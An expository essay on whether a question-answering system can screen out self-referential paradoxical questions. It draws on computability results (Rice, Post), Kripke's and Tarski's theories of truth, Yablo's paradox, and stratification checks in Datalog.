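Whether a program contains a copy of the system is a property of its text, not of what it computes, so Rice's theorem does not directly cover it. Two programs can compute the same thing even if only one of them contains a copy, which it never runs. A screen can search a program's text for an exact copy of the system's code, and the search always finishes, but this is a poor test. It would refuse the question about the Fermat search, where the copy is unused, and it would miss a copy that someone has rewritten or compressed.

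The statement "This program will at some point run a copy of the system" is closer to what the designer wants to know, but Rice's theorem does not cover it either, because a program could run the copy, ignore its answer and still compute the same thing as a program that never ran it. The argument about the star does cover it, because *P* runs the copy exactly when *M* halts.

### What a cautious screen must refuse

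If no screen can be perfect, a designer may prefer one that refuses too many questions to one that refuses too few. Let *S* be a screen that always finishes and never admits a paradoxical question about the star. *S* must then refuse some harmless ones, and anyone with the code for *S* and the system can construct an example.

We can write a machine *N* that obtains its own text, writes out the question about the star for the case *M* = *N*, and runs *S* on that question. *N* halts if *S* admits the question and runs forever if *S* refuses it. If *S* admitted the question, *N* would halt and the question would be paradoxical, but by assumption *S* never admits a paradoxical question. So *S* refuses it and *N* runs forever. The program *P* built around *N* therefore never prints a star, and the true answer to the question is no.

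*N* runs forever, but it would have halted if *S* had admitted the question. Since the text of *N* is fixed, "no" is the true answer, and a second system with a different screen could give that answer safely. *S* was arguably right to refuse the question, because any answer from the first system would have turned out wrong. Even so, the first system withheld a true answer because of a fact about its own screen.

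The argument also works for lists. Suppose a program *L* lists only machines that never halt. We can write a machine that runs *L* and halts if its own text appears on the list. Its text cannot appear, because the machine would then halt and *L* would have listed a machine that halts. So the machine runs forever, and *L* does not list it. Given any such *L*, a program can compute a machine that never halts and that *L* omits.

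A set is productive if some program can take the text of any program that lists only members of the set and compute a member that the list leaves out. The definition goes back to Post's *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems* (1944). Post called a set "creative" if a program can list it and everything outside it forms a productive set. The machines that halt form a creative set. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Creative set* notes that the provable formulas in many formal theories do too.

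Post also shows how one omission leads to infinitely many. Adding *N* to the machines whose questions *S* admits gives a list that still contains only machines that never halt, so the construction produces another machine that never halts and is not on the list. Adding that machine and repeating the construction produces more machines, all different, and *S* refuses the question about each of them. A program could carry out all these repetitions, but its results would form another list, and the construction would produce a machine missing from that list too.

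Post concluded that mathematical thinking "is, and must remain, essentially creative". That goes beyond the theorem, which shows only that no single program lists every case. The theorem leaves open whether people could do better.

Caution can have much worse consequences than this. Post constructs a set *Z* by going through all programs that list numbers and taking from the *i*th list the first number greater than 2*i*, if there is one. A program can list *Z*. Only the first *n* − 1 lists can contribute numbers up to 2*n*, so fewer than half of those numbers are in *Z*, and infinitely many numbers are left out. Yet every infinite set that a program can list shares at least one number with *Z*.

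Let the machine *Mₓ* halt if *x* appears on the list of *Z*. The question about the star is harmless for the infinitely many *x* outside *Z*. But a screen that admits no paradoxical question can admit only finitely many of these harmless questions. Otherwise the admitted numbers would form an infinite listable set disjoint from *Z*, and no such set exists.

A designer can recover some coverage by having the screen admit a question about the star only if it comes with a formal proof that *M* never halts. Checking a proof always finishes, even when finding it took centuries, so the screen could admit the Fermat question as soon as someone supplied the proof. If the axioms prove nothing false, the screen lets no paradoxical question of this kind through. It still refuses infinitely many harmless questions, because nobody has a proof or the axioms don't allow one.

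### Finite machines and time limits

Turing's theorem assumes machines with unlimited memory, but real computers have finite memory. A machine with *b* bits of memory has at most 2ᵇ states. If it has not halted after 2ᵇ steps, it has been in some state twice and will repeat itself forever. A screen could therefore determine whether *M* halts by running it for 2ᵇ steps. But one kilobyte of memory has more than 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so this works in practice only for very small machines or those with a simple structure.

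The paradox also arises in a finite setting. *The Solver's Paradox for SAT* (Rosko, 2026) uses a small language of logical circuits that read streams of bits. A solver reads the code of an expression and an input, and outputs whether the expression holds for that input. For each solver *S*, the language contains an expression *d* that feeds *S* two copies of *d*'s input and reverses the result. If the input is the code of *d*, then *d* holds exactly when *S* outputs that it doesn't. So *S* is wrong about *d*, which is only six bits longer than *S*.

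Rosko proves a similar result for verifiers, which accept a claim if some piece of evidence passes a check. For a verifier built as a plain circuit with *n* parts, the problematic claim is that a certain logical formula, no larger than the verifier, cannot be made true. This claim is decidable, because a truth table with at most 2ⁿ rows settles it. But if the verifier never accepts a false claim, then this claim is true and the verifier fails to accept it, much as *F* abstains on *D*.

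The table can become an expression of the language. An expression that correctly evaluates all expressions of up to *n* bits by brute force needs at least 3ⁿ⁺¹ − 3 bits, and it is wrong about an expression six bits longer than itself. A cleverer evaluator might be much shorter, but Rosko proves that it needs at least (*n* − 4)(*n* + 2) bits, which is 9,792 bits when *n* is 100. So a system may be able to answer every question about programs much smaller than itself, but not every question about programs of its own size.

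Time limits are more useful than memory limits. If *M* has to stop within a stated number of steps, the screen can run it for that many steps and check whether it stops. This is practical only for short limits. A limit of 10³⁰ steps takes 31 digits to write, but a computer that performs a billion steps per second would need about 30 trillion years to reach it.

A short time limit on *P* itself removes the paradox. Suppose the system accepts only questions about what a program does in its first ten minutes, and answers them by running the program for ten minutes on the same kind of computer. *P* can start a copy of the system, but the copy needs at least ten minutes to answer. The time runs out before *P* can react, so no star appears and the answer "no" is correct. The screen only has to read the time limit in the question, so it always finishes. However, the system cannot answer questions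 about anything that takes longer than its own calculation, and its answers always arrive after the program could have finished.

Requiring a program to finish eventually, without a fixed limit, doesn't help if the question covers infinitely many inputs. "Does this program print a star on any input?" remains undecidable even if every run finishes. Rice extends his theorem to programs that finish on every input, and remarks that a further restriction to primitive recursive functions doesn't help either. Programs for these functions use only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts.

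### Random answers and secret code

A system could toss coins, so that *P* cannot work out which answer the user will receive. The question then has to be about one particular run of *P*. Suppose that *M* halts, and that the system answers yes with probability *p* and no with probability 1 − *p*. *P* runs its copy with fresh coin tosses, so it prints a star with probability 1 − *p*. The user's answer is right only if it differs from the answer that the copy gave to *P*. The chance of that is

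*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is never more than one half. A system that always answers can therefore do no better than a coin toss.

The random system is sound on this question only if it always abstains. If it has any chance of answering yes, both copies may answer yes, in which case *P* prints no star and the user gets a wrong answer. If it never answers yes, *P* is certain to print the star, so any "no" is wrong.

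If the system publishes its answers, *P* does not need the system's code. It can wait for the answer, read it and do the opposite, and so could a person. The question should then set a deadline, for example "Will *P* print a star by midnight?", and *P* should treat no answer by eleven o'clock as an abstention, so that a system that never answers does not keep it waiting. A search for copies of the system finds nothing, because *P* contains the address of a web page and none of the system's code. Keeping the code secret or adding randomness does not help either, because *P* reacts to the same answer that the user received.

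Withholding the answer until midnight works, but the answer is then useless to anyone who needs it sooner. *P* finds no answer at eleven and prints the star, so a sealed "yes" is correct if *M* has halted by then.

### A forecast with a deadline

Engineers could build a version of *P* in a laboratory. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) considers the computers that run quantum experiments. These computers increasingly analyse an experiment and adjust its settings while it is running. The paper supposes that such a computer contains a predictor that reads a complete description of an experiment and forecasts, by a fixed deadline, whether the result will be 0 or 1.

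For any such predictor, the paper constructs an experiment that the predictor gets wrong. Kleene's theorem lets the experiment's controller obtain a full description of the experiment. The controller runs the predictor on this description, gets a forecast *b*, and sets the result to 1 − *b*. It then reverses its intermediate calculations so that only the result remains for the final measurement.

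The simplest design uses a single photon. A beam splitter divides its path in two, and a second one recombines the paths in front of two detectors. A phase shift of 0 on one path sends the photon to the first detector, and a shift of π sends it to the second. The controller picks the shift that contradicts the forecast. The photon must still be in flight when the shift takes effect, so its flight has to last longer than the calculation and the switching combined. Light travels about 200 metres through optical fibre in a microsecond, so a predictor that takes a millisecond would require some 200 kilometres of fibre. The paper is a proposal and reports no data. It estimates that the largest error would usually come from imperfect interference. If the contrast between the two detectors is 98%, the photon reaches the wrong one about 1% of the time.

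Giving the predictor more time does not help. If its code is *k* bits long and its deadline is τ(*k*) steps, the controller has the contradictory result ready after at most

τ(*k*) + *g*(*k*) + 1

steps, where *g* is a polynomial that covers the work of assembling the experiment. The self-referential program at its core is longer than the predictor's code by only a constant amount. So if the predictor is efficient, the experiment that defeats it is efficient too. The deadline matters because the controller would otherwise have no moment at which it could count on having a forecast.

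The argument doesn't depend on quantum mechanics, and an ordinary computer connected to a lamp would work too. Wani and colleagues chose quantum equipment because its controllers already combine stored descriptions, fast analysis and immediate adjustment. They also argue that a random predictor is certain to fail, which is true if the controller reads the same forecast that counts as the prediction. If the forecast that counts comes from a separate run with new coin tosses, the predictor may be right up to half the time, as calculated above.

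The paper presents its experiment as a practical version of Wolpert's theorem about Laplace. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) gives an earlier statement of the theorem, which shows that it assumes little. The theorem holds even if the program that makes the prediction already contains the correct answer, because the question is about the device's conclusion, and that conclusion is what has to be right. It also holds if the "prediction" comes after the event, so it limits observation and memory too. Wolpert later noted that it holds whether or not the universe has only finitely many possible states. The theorem rules out only a device that can infer every fact; for any single fact, some device can infer it.

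Wolpert also gives a version with probabilities, for two devices that try to infer each other's conclusions. A device's accuracy is its chance of being right minus its chance of being wrong, averaged over the questions "Is the other device's conclusion yes?" and "Is the other device's conclusion no?". If each device has two settings, chosen by independent fair coin flips, the product of the two accuracies cannot exceed 1/4. Both devices can reach an accuracy of 1/2, for instance by always being right on one question and guessing on the other.

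Wolpert defines the fact that defeats a device but does not describe how to build a machine that produces it, or what resources the machine would need. Wani and colleagues describe both. Unlike Wolpert, they must assume that the forecast can influence the result during the same run. Their predictor, like Wolpert's device, must always answer. Their construction guarantees only one failure, on an experiment designed to cause it, so a predictor could still be right about nearly everything that a laboratory does.

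The proposed remedy is to cut the loop, so that no one has to inspect each experiment for paradox. In a "Gödel-safe" design, the description of the running experiment cannot influence any setting that affects the result of that run. The controller may still react to measurements, record its analysis of the experiment, and use that analysis to set up later runs. Engineers can enforce the separation by keeping the description in a separate memory, or by leaving out the connection between the predictor and the controls. Existing systems for correcting errors in quantum computers already comply, because they calculate corrections from measurements and never read their own instructions.

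The rule is sufficient but not necessary, so it forbids some harmless designs, as a cautious screen does. An error-correcting controller could not save time by checking its own queue of pending instructions, or adjust itself to a live measure of its workload, so it would have to allow for the slowest possible calculation every time. The rule also covers only influences within a run, and it lets the controller react to sensors. If someone made the forecast before the run and displayed it where a sensor could read it, the controller could still do the opposite, so the designers would also have to hide the forecast from the sensors.

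## A question that is self-referential only if the facts make it so

Whether the question about the star is paradoxical depends on whether the machine *M* halts. No program can determine this for every machine, but the text of *M* does fix the answer. For some other questions, even a perfect analysis of the text would fail, because the paradox depends on events that the text doesn't determine.

*Outline of a Theory of Truth* (Kripke, 1975) uses an example from Watergate. Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Suppose that Jones has said nothing else about Watergate and that Nixon has made ten other assertions about it. Jones is right if six or more of those ten are false, and wrong if six or more are true.

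If five of Nixon's other ten assertions are true and five are false, his remark about Jones determines whether most of his eleven assertions are false. If Jones's remark is true, then Nixon's is also true, so only five of the eleven are false and Jones's remark is false. If Jones's remark is false, then so is Nixon's, which makes six of the eleven false and Jones's remark true.

Kripke concludes that there can be "no syntactic or semantic 'sieve'" that removes the bad cases and keeps the good ones. Jones's sentence has the same grammar and meaning however truthful Nixon has been, so no test of grammar or meaning can tell the cases apart. Jones and Nixon may both fail to notice that anything is wrong. Kripke gives the example of Bertrand Russell, who supposedly asked G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth and regarded Moore's "no" as his only falsehood. But if everything else Moore said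 was true, his "no" was paradoxical, and Russell missed this despite being known for his work on paradoxes.

### Five questions in a day

The example also applies to a question-answering system. Suppose people ask a system five questions in one day, and the fifth is "Will most of today's answers be no?" The system has given a definite answer to each of the first four.

| First four answers | If the fifth answer is yes | If the fifth answer is no | Correct answer |
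|---|---|---|---|
| Three or four are no | At least three of five are no | At least four of five are no | Yes |
| Two are no, two are yes | Two of five are no | Three of five are no | None |
| None or one is no | At most one of five is no | At most two of five are no | No |

In the first and last rows, the system's fifth answer does not affect which answer is correct. The reaction function is constant, so the question is not self-referential. In the middle row, the same words form a paradoxical question. If the system abstains, it has given four answers, two of them no, so "no" becomes correct, as it does when the system abstains on "Will you answer no to this question?"

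An earlier refusal can create the paradox. Suppose the first four answers would have been no, no, no and yes, but an overcautious screen refused the third question, leaving two noes and a yes. If the system answers yes to the fifth question, the count is two to two, so there is no majority for no and the answer is wrong. If it answers no, the count is three to one for no, so that answer is wrong too. There would have been no paradox if the system had answered the third question. This time abstaining makes "yes" correct, because two of the day's three answers are no.

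A screen that can read the day's record only has to count. But if the same question comes first thing in the morning, the screen has to predict what people will ask for the rest of the day and how the system will answer.

### When the deciding facts lie outside the system

Suppose a newspaper asks four people and the system, "Will most of the five answers be no?", and all five reply in sealed envelopes. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the deciding facts are now in other people's envelopes. If the four people answer by tossing coins, the probability that they split two against two, which makes either answer from the system wrong, is 6/16, or 37.5%. With a hundred people instead of four, the probability of an even split is about 8%. A screen that has no access to the other answers must either refuse a question that is harmless about 92% of the time or let it through and accept an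 8% chance that either answer would be wrong.

Any fact can take the place of the envelopes. Take the question "Is there life on Jupiter's moon Europa, or will you answer no to this question?" If Europa has life, "yes" is correct whatever the system does. If it has none, the answer depends only on the second half, which is the original paradox. A screen that refused this question only if it was paradoxical would therefore reveal whether there is life on Europa. Any other yes-or-no question could replace the first half, so a perfect screen would need the correct answer to every one of them.

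This obstacle differs from the one Turing and Rice found because the screen lacks information, which more computing time cannot supply. Kripke's conclusion is also narrower than theirs in one respect, since it only rules out a test that examines the question without consulting the facts. But people ask a system questions because they lack the facts, and often the system lacks them too.

Kripke concludes that statements about truth are bound to be "risky". We make them hoping that the facts won't make them paradoxical.

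### Tarski's levels of language

The classic way to avoid the risk is to restrict the language. In the 1930s Tarski proved that a language with ordinary logic and enough arithmetic cannot contain a word that applies to exactly its own true sentences. If it could, the diagonal lemma would produce a sentence equivalent to the statement that it is not true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) describes Tarski's remedy as a series of languages. The first describes the world and has no word for truth. The second adds "true₁", which applies only to sentences of the first. The third adds "true₂", which covers the first two languages, and so on. Nobody can form "This sentence is not true" in any of these languages, because each version of "true" applies only to sentences from languages below the one that introduces it.

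A designer could number questions in the same way. Questions at level 0 would be about the world, and questions at level 1 could also be about answers at level 0. (The Scientist AI design also arranges statements about its own answers in levels.) The screen would only need to check the numbers, so it would always finish. On the day with two noes and two yeses, the fifth question would have to become "Will most of today's answers to level-0 questions be no?" The system can safely answer no, since two out of four is not most.

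Kripke objects that speakers cannot assign the levels in advance. Someone who says "All of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false" wants to cover everything Nixon said about it, so "false" needs a higher level than any of Nixon's remarks require. But Nixon may have said that his chief of staff, Haldeman, was telling the truth when Haldeman said that the White House lawyer, Dean, had lied. The level of that remark depends on what Dean said, which the speaker may never have heard. If the speaker's level is too low, the statement does not cover all of Nixon's remarks.

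Suppose Dean says that all of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false, and Nixon says the same of Dean's, each meaning to include the other's remark. No choice of levels works in Tarski's scheme, because each remark would have to be at a higher level than the other. Yet the facts often give both remarks a clear truth value. If Dean has said at least one other thing about Watergate that is true, Nixon's remark is false. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate is also false, Dean's remark is true.

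Dividing truth into levels has further drawbacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) points out that even "It is true that it is true that 2 + 2 = 4" then requires two different words for truth. The phrase "true at some level" would bring the paradox back, so defenders of the levels have to explain why nobody may use it.

Kripke's objection is stronger against levels as an account of ordinary speech than as a rule for designers. A system with a record of its past answers could look up their levels and choose a higher one, so the person asking would not have to. The record does not help with answers the system has yet to give, or with what other people have said. Such a ban also always forbids the harmless exchanges between Dean and Nixon along with the paradoxical ones.

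### Filling in truth values by stages

Kripke's own construction keeps a single word "true" and lets the facts determine the levels. We start without having decided which sentences the word applies to, and evaluate those we can without knowing this, such as "Snow is white". We then apply "true" to the true ones and withhold it from the false ones. This lets us evaluate more sentences, and we repeat the procedure.

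We evaluate sentences with undecided parts by Kleene's rules. "*A* or *B*" is true as soon as one part is true, even if the other has no value yet. "All of these are false" is false as soon as one of them turns out true, and true only once all of them have turned out false. Under these rules, a later stage can assign a missing value but can never change one already assigned.

Suppose Dean has made one true statement about the burglary, and all Nixon's other statements are false statements about the burglary. Stage 0 assigns truth values to all these statements. At stage 1, Nixon's remark that everything Dean says is false is found false, because of Dean's true statement. At stage 2, Dean's remark that everything Nixon says is false is found true. Dean's remark is therefore two levels above the plain facts, though Dean never had to choose a level.

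The procedure must eventually stop producing new values, because each productive stage removes some sentences from the set still without values. It may need infinitely many stages, and more after those. In the endless series "Snow is white", "'Snow is white' is true", and so on, each sentence gets its value at a different finite stage, so the statement that all of them are true can get its value only after every finite stage.

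Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it gets a truth value in this way and ungrounded if it never does. "This sentence is false" and "This sentence is true" are both ungrounded, but only the first is paradoxical. To separate them, Kripke considers every assignment of truth values that another round of the procedure would leave unchanged. He calls each one a fixed point, though here it covers a whole language rather than a single answer. A sentence is paradoxical if it has no truth value in any fixed point. The resulting kinds of sentence match the four kinds of question.

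| Sentence | Values in the unchanging assignments | Corresponding question |
|---|---|---|
| "Snow is white" | True in all | "Is seven a prime number?" |
| "Either this sentence or its negation is true" | True in some, false in none | "Will you give this question a definite answer?" |
| "This sentence is true" | True in some, false in others | "Will you answer yes to this question?" |
| "This sentence is false" | No value in any | "Will you answer no to this question?" |

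A system that abstained on every ungrounded question would refuse the last three, although only the last is paradoxical. But it would handle the day of five questions well. If three of the first four answers are no, the fifth question has a value whatever happens next, but if the answers split two to two, it has no value.

Anyone can report in ordinary language that a system refused a question, but it is harder to report that a sentence has no truth value. In Kripke's language, "This sentence is false" has no value, and neither does "'This sentence is false' is not true". Kripke admits that one can only say from outside the language, in a richer one, that the first sentence is not true, and he calls this a "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy".

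### How hard groundedness is to recognise

Kripke defines groundedness exactly, but his definition does not supply a test for it. In 1986 the logician John Burgess showed that, for a language that includes arithmetic, the set of sentences Kripke's construction makes true is Π¹₁-complete, in the terminology of Speranski's *Notes on the computational aspects of Kripke's theory of truth* (2017).

A Π¹₁ problem is to determine whether some arithmetical condition holds for every *set* of whole numbers, and even an infinite list cannot include all such sets. Identifying the truths of Kripke's construction is a "complete" Π¹₁ problem, which means that a program can convert any other Π¹₁ problem into it. So no program can list these truths, and even an imaginary device that correctly answered every question of ordinary arithmetic could not determine which sentences are among them. The halting problem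 is easier, since a program can list the machines that halt.

Recognising grounded sentences is just as hard, for the same reason that a perfect screen would reveal whether there is life on Europa. For any sentence *A*, we can form the sentence *B*, "*A*, or this whole sentence is false". *B* is true and grounded if *A* is true, but it never gets a value if *A* is false or has no value. A test for groundedness could therefore be used to test whether any sentence *A* is true.

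The number of stages is correspondingly large. Mathematicians use the infinite ordinals to number stages that come after all the finite ones, and a program can describe many of these ordinals. Kripke's construction over arithmetic finishes only at the first ordinal that no program can describe. Other ways of defining truth do not make the problem easy. In Burgess's survey of the main alternatives, as the philosopher Philip Kremer summarises it, the simplest sets of truths belong either to this class or to the one obtained by replacing "for every set" with "there is a set".

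These results require a language with infinitely many sentences and all of arithmetic. The stages end almost at once with five questions a day, and they end quickly in a finite database, even for a rule that refers to itself, such as "a position is won if some move leads to a lost one".

### An endless list of questions

Many philosophers had assumed that a paradox of this kind requires a loop, so a complete ban on self-reference would at least prevent it. In 1993, Yablo challenged this assumption in *Paradox without Self-Reference* with an infinite list of sentences, each saying that all the later ones are untrue.

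In question form, every item on the list is "Will you answer no to every later question?", and the system must answer each with yes or no. Suppose it correctly answers yes to question 5. Then it answers no to question 6 and to every question after that, which means the correct answer to question 6 was yes and its no was wrong. The same reasoning applies to any other question, so a system that makes no mistakes must always answer no. But then the correct answer to question 1 is yes, so the system has made a mistake.

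The system makes infinitely many mistakes whatever it does. If it answers yes infinitely often, every yes is wrong because another yes comes later. Otherwise, it answers only no from some point on, and all those noes are wrong.

A finite list causes no trouble. No questions follow the last one, so it is trivially true that the system answers no to every later question, and the correct answer is yes. Every earlier question has that yes after it, so the correct answer to each is no. For a list of four, the answers are no, no, no and yes.

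An endless list is also harmless if each question is about only finitely many later ones. If each asks "Will you answer no to both of the next two questions?", the system can repeat yes, no, no forever and always be right. In *A Topological Approach to Yablo's Paradox*, Bernardi proves more generally that no paradox arises if each answer depends continuously on later ones, which here means that finitely many later answers are enough to determine it.

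A screen that checks questions one at a time will find nothing wrong with Yablo's list. The correct answer to question 5 depends on the system's answers to questions 6, 7 and so on, but not on its answer to question 5. If earlier answers do not influence later ones, each question has a constant reaction function. Checking a million questions together does not help either, because the mistakes can always come later. If the system answers no to the first million and yes to the next one, all million noes are correct.

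Abstaining does help, and the system need not do it often. Suppose it abstains on questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and answers no to all the others. Each no is correct, because an abstention is not a no and there is always another abstention later in the sequence. Any other endless series of abstentions would also work, but a finite number would not, because the paradox would recur after the last one. So the system has to abstain on some of the questions, but nothing about an individual question marks it as one of them.

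Levels of language prevent the paradox only if there is a lowest level. If the levels continued downwards forever, each question on the list could have its own level, above the levels of all later questions, and none would break the rule against referring upwards. In Kripke's construction, the whole list is ungrounded because no question on it leads back to a plain fact.

### Whether the list refers to itself

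Philosophers still disagree about whether Yablo avoided self-reference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox* sets out the main objection, which Graham Priest published in 1997. We can't write out an endless list, so we have to specify it by a rule. Priest's version of the rule uses the predicate "no number greater than *x* satisfies this predicate", which refers to itself even though no sentence on the list does. His objection has some support from ordinary arithmetic, where no contradiction follows from the sentences taken one by one, and the proof needs the general statement that covers them all.

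Roy Sorensen agreed with Yablo. He imagined an endless queue of students, each of whom thinks "Some of the students behind me are now thinking an untruth". No student's thought is about itself, yet there is no consistent way to say which thoughts are true. Sorensen conjectured that one could remove the self-reference from every paradox of this family. Roy Cook later proved this for the paradoxes of one simple formal language, using a method that turns "This sentence is false" into Yablo's list.

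Cook and Hannes Leitgeb also challenged Priest's objection by pointing out that every predicate in arithmetic, including the harmless ones, is equivalent to one that refers to itself in Priest's sense. This kind of circularity therefore does not explain why Yablo's list is paradoxical. Cook then built a version of the list from infinitely long sentences, each of which names every later sentence individually and needs no self-referential predicate. Priest replies to such constructions that finite people can reason about infinitely many cases only through a finite rule. Leitgeb (2002), in *What Is a Self-Referential Sentence?*, complained that the two sides had argued about which sentences are self-referential without discussing what the term means.

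If someone submits the rule for the whole list, the screen can examine the rule and may detect the circularity that Priest describes. If the questions arrive one at a time, the screen has only "Will you answer no to every later question?" to examine. If the next question is "Is seven prime?", the correct answer to the first is no, because the system will answer yes to the second. Whether the first question belongs to a paradoxical list depends on what people ask later.

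## A database language that does ban circular questions

A database system avoids this uncertainty about later questions, because its users supply all the rules and facts before it answers anything. One language for such systems is Datalog. A Datalog program combines facts, such as "there is a flight from Oslo to Rome", with rules that derive further facts. Two rules are enough to work out which cities a traveller can reach:

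```
reach(x, y) if flight(x, y)
reach(x, y) if flight(x, z) and reach(z, y)
```

The second rule defines "reach" in terms of itself, which is harmless. The system starts with the stored flights and applies the rules until nothing new appears. Each round can only add pairs of cities, and there are finitely many pairs, so the process stops.

Rules may also contain "not". To find the pairs of cities with no connection, a programmer can add:

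```
cutoff(x, y) if city(x) and city(y) and not reach(x, y)
```

The system treats a fact as false if the rules fail to derive it, so it has to finish working out "reach" before it starts on "cutoff".

No such order exists for the rule "*p* if not *p*". If *p* is false, the rule makes it true, but then its only rule no longer applies and nothing supports it. *Negation in Datalog*, a chapter of a 1995 textbook by Serge Abiteboul, Richard Hull and Victor Vianu, gives this rule as an example of a program with no fixed point. "Will you answer no to this question?" has the same form. The pair of rules "*p* if not *q*" and "*q* if not *p*" instead has two stable readings, one in which only *p* is true and one in which only *q* is, and the program provides no basis for choosing between them.

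### Looking for loops through "not"

In the late 1980s, Apt, Blair and Walker proposed a three-step screen that excludes both programs. Allen Van Gelder and others proposed it independently.

1. Draw a point for each relation that the rules define.
2. Draw an arrow from each relation to every relation that its rules use, and mark the arrow if the rule uses that relation under a "not".
3. Reject the program if any loop of arrows contains a marked one.

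In the flight program, "reach" has an unmarked arrow to itself and "cutoff" has a marked arrow to "reach". The program passes because no loop contains the marked arrow. The rule "*p* if not *p*" fails because *p* has a marked arrow to itself, and the pair of rules about *p* and *q* fails because two marked arrows form a loop.

A program that passes the check is called "stratified" because its relations fall into numbered layers, or strata. Each relation uses "not" only on relations in lower layers, so the system can complete one layer before starting the next. The layers resemble Tarski's levels of language, but the check computes the numbers, and a relation may refer to relations in its own layer as long as it does not apply "not" to them. There may be several ways to number the layers, and *Negation in Datalog* proves that they all lead to the same answers.

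*The Complexity of Local Stratification* (Cholak and Blair, 1991) states that the check takes time proportional to the length of the program. The check does not use the facts in the database, so a program that passes is safe with every database. *Convergence of Datalog over (Pre-) Semirings* (2021) describes stratified Datalog as the most common way in practice to add "not" to the language.

A more permissive check would count the marked arrows in each loop. *Tie-Breaking Semantics and Structural Totality* (1997) shows that a program has at least one consistent reading if no loop contains an odd number of marked arrows. This check would accept the pair about *p* and *q*, but the system would then have to choose between the two readings.

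### A game that the check always rejects

Consider a game in which two players take turns moving a piece along arrows between positions. A player who cannot move loses. One rule describes which positions are won for the player about to move:

```
win(x) if move(x, y) and not win(y)
```

In one program, a position is won if some move leads to a position that is not won for the opponent. Both the original check and the more permissive one reject this program because "win" has a marked arrow to itself.

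*Games and Argumentation* (Ludäscher and Xia, 2023) describes two colouring rules that a person can use to solve a small board with a pencil. A position is lost if every move from it leads to a won position, so a position with no moves is lost from the start. A position is won if some move from it leads to a lost one. When neither rule can colour any more positions, the uncoloured ones are drawn.

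| Moves on the board | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* | Lost | Won | Lost |
| *a* to *b*, *b* to *a* | Drawn | Drawn | Not on the board |
| *a* to *b*, *b* to *a*, *b* to *c* | Lost | Won | Lost |

On the first board, *c* is a dead end, so *b* is won, and *a* is lost because its only move leads to *b*. The second board has no dead end, so the colouring never starts. The players can move back and forth forever, and neither can force a win. The third board contains the same loop, but a player at *b* can leave it and win by moving to *c*, so every position has a definite value.

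The check examines only the rule, so it rejects the program for all three boards, which differ only in their facts, as do the cases of Jones's remark about Nixon. The database designer accepts this limitation and bans the wording altogether, which excludes the two harmless boards as well as the third.

Requiring a true-or-false answer would not solve the second board correctly. Baumgartner, in *The Well-Founded Model*, gives an example containing the same pair of positions. It has two consistent readings, one in which *a* is won and *b* is lost, and one in which the reverse holds. Both are wrong, because the game is a draw. If three positions lead round in a circle, there is no consistent reading, because if *a* is won, then *b* is not, so *c* is won, so *a* is not. *Logica-TGD* (2025) notes that a board may have no such reading, one or several, and that none has to match the correct solution.

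### Whether another wording would pass

The rejection would matter little if some other stratified program could solve the game. But stratified programs cannot express every "fixpoint query", a large class of questions, including the game, that a system can answer by repeating one step until nothing changes. In 1985 Ashok Chandra and David Harel published a proof that they could, and for a time researchers believed it. According to a review of Phokion Kolaitis's *The expressive power of stratified logic programs*, Kolaitis noticed a difficulty in the proof, and Elias Dahlhaus found the result to be false in 1987. Kolaitis then established what stratified programs can express.

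The proof concerns a game on trees whose leaves are either black or white. Two players take turns moving down from the root. The first player wins if the second player's last move ends on a black leaf.

Suppose the root has ten branches and each branch has ten leaves. In one tree, the first branch has only black leaves and every other branch has exactly one white leaf. The first player wins by taking the first branch. In another tree, every branch has exactly one white leaf, so the second player can always reach a white leaf and win. The two trees differ in only one of their hundred leaves. Taller trees repeat this pattern, with the difference further from the root.

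Every stratified program gives the same answer on some pair of such trees, one won and one lost. To tell the trees apart, a program has to alternate between "some move" and "every reply" at each level, and without further help each "every" requires a "not". A stratified program has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot do this for trees of every height.

Adding a move from every black leaf to a white leaf converts this tree game into the game with the one-line rule. If the second player's last move reaches a black leaf, the first player now moves to a white leaf, and the second player is stuck and loses. If the second player's last move reaches a white leaf instead, the first player is stuck and loses. A stratified program that solved the one-rule game would therefore also solve the tree game. No stratified program can do that, so under the ban the question cannot be asked in any wording.

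The proof assumes that the database's entries have no order. If they are ordered, a stratified program can solve the game. To establish that a position *x* is lost, the program goes through all positions from first to last. It passes a position if *x* has no move to it or if that position is won. If it gets past the last one, every move from *x* leads to a won position, so *x* is lost. The program applies "not" only to the stored table of moves, never to "won". *Negation in Datalog* states more generally that, on ordered databases, stratified programs express exactly the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the database. Most real databases contain numbers and text, which have a natural order, so in practice a programmer can often still get the answer under the ban by writing a longer program.

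### Checking individual facts

The ordinary check treats each relation as a unit, so it rejects some programs in which no individual fact depends on itself. Suppose that s(x) means the number after *x*:

```
even(0)
even(s(x)) if not even(x)
```

Here "even" has a marked arrow to itself. Yet whether 3 is even depends only on whether 2 is, which depends on 1 and then on 0, where the chain stops. Teodor Przymusinski proposed a finer test, local stratification, that accepts this program. A program passes if it has no endless chain of facts in which each depends on the next through a "not". Going round a loop forever counts as an endless chain.

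The finer test gains little in Datalog, because Datalog has no symbols like *s* that build new values from old ones. *Negation in Datalog* notes that if a program's rules name no particular person or thing, it passes the finer test exactly when it passes the ordinary one. The game fails even on a board without loops, because the test considers every possible instance of the rule, including "win(a) if move(a, a) and not win(a)", even though the board has no such move. A designer could first delete the instances that require missing moves, and the first board would then pass. The third would still fail because *a* and *b* depend on each other, even though all its positions have definite values.

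With symbols like *s*, the finer test accepts many more programs, but no algorithm can carry it out for every program. Cholak and Blair proved that recognising locally stratified programs is Π¹₁-complete, as hard as recognising the true sentences in Kripke's construction.

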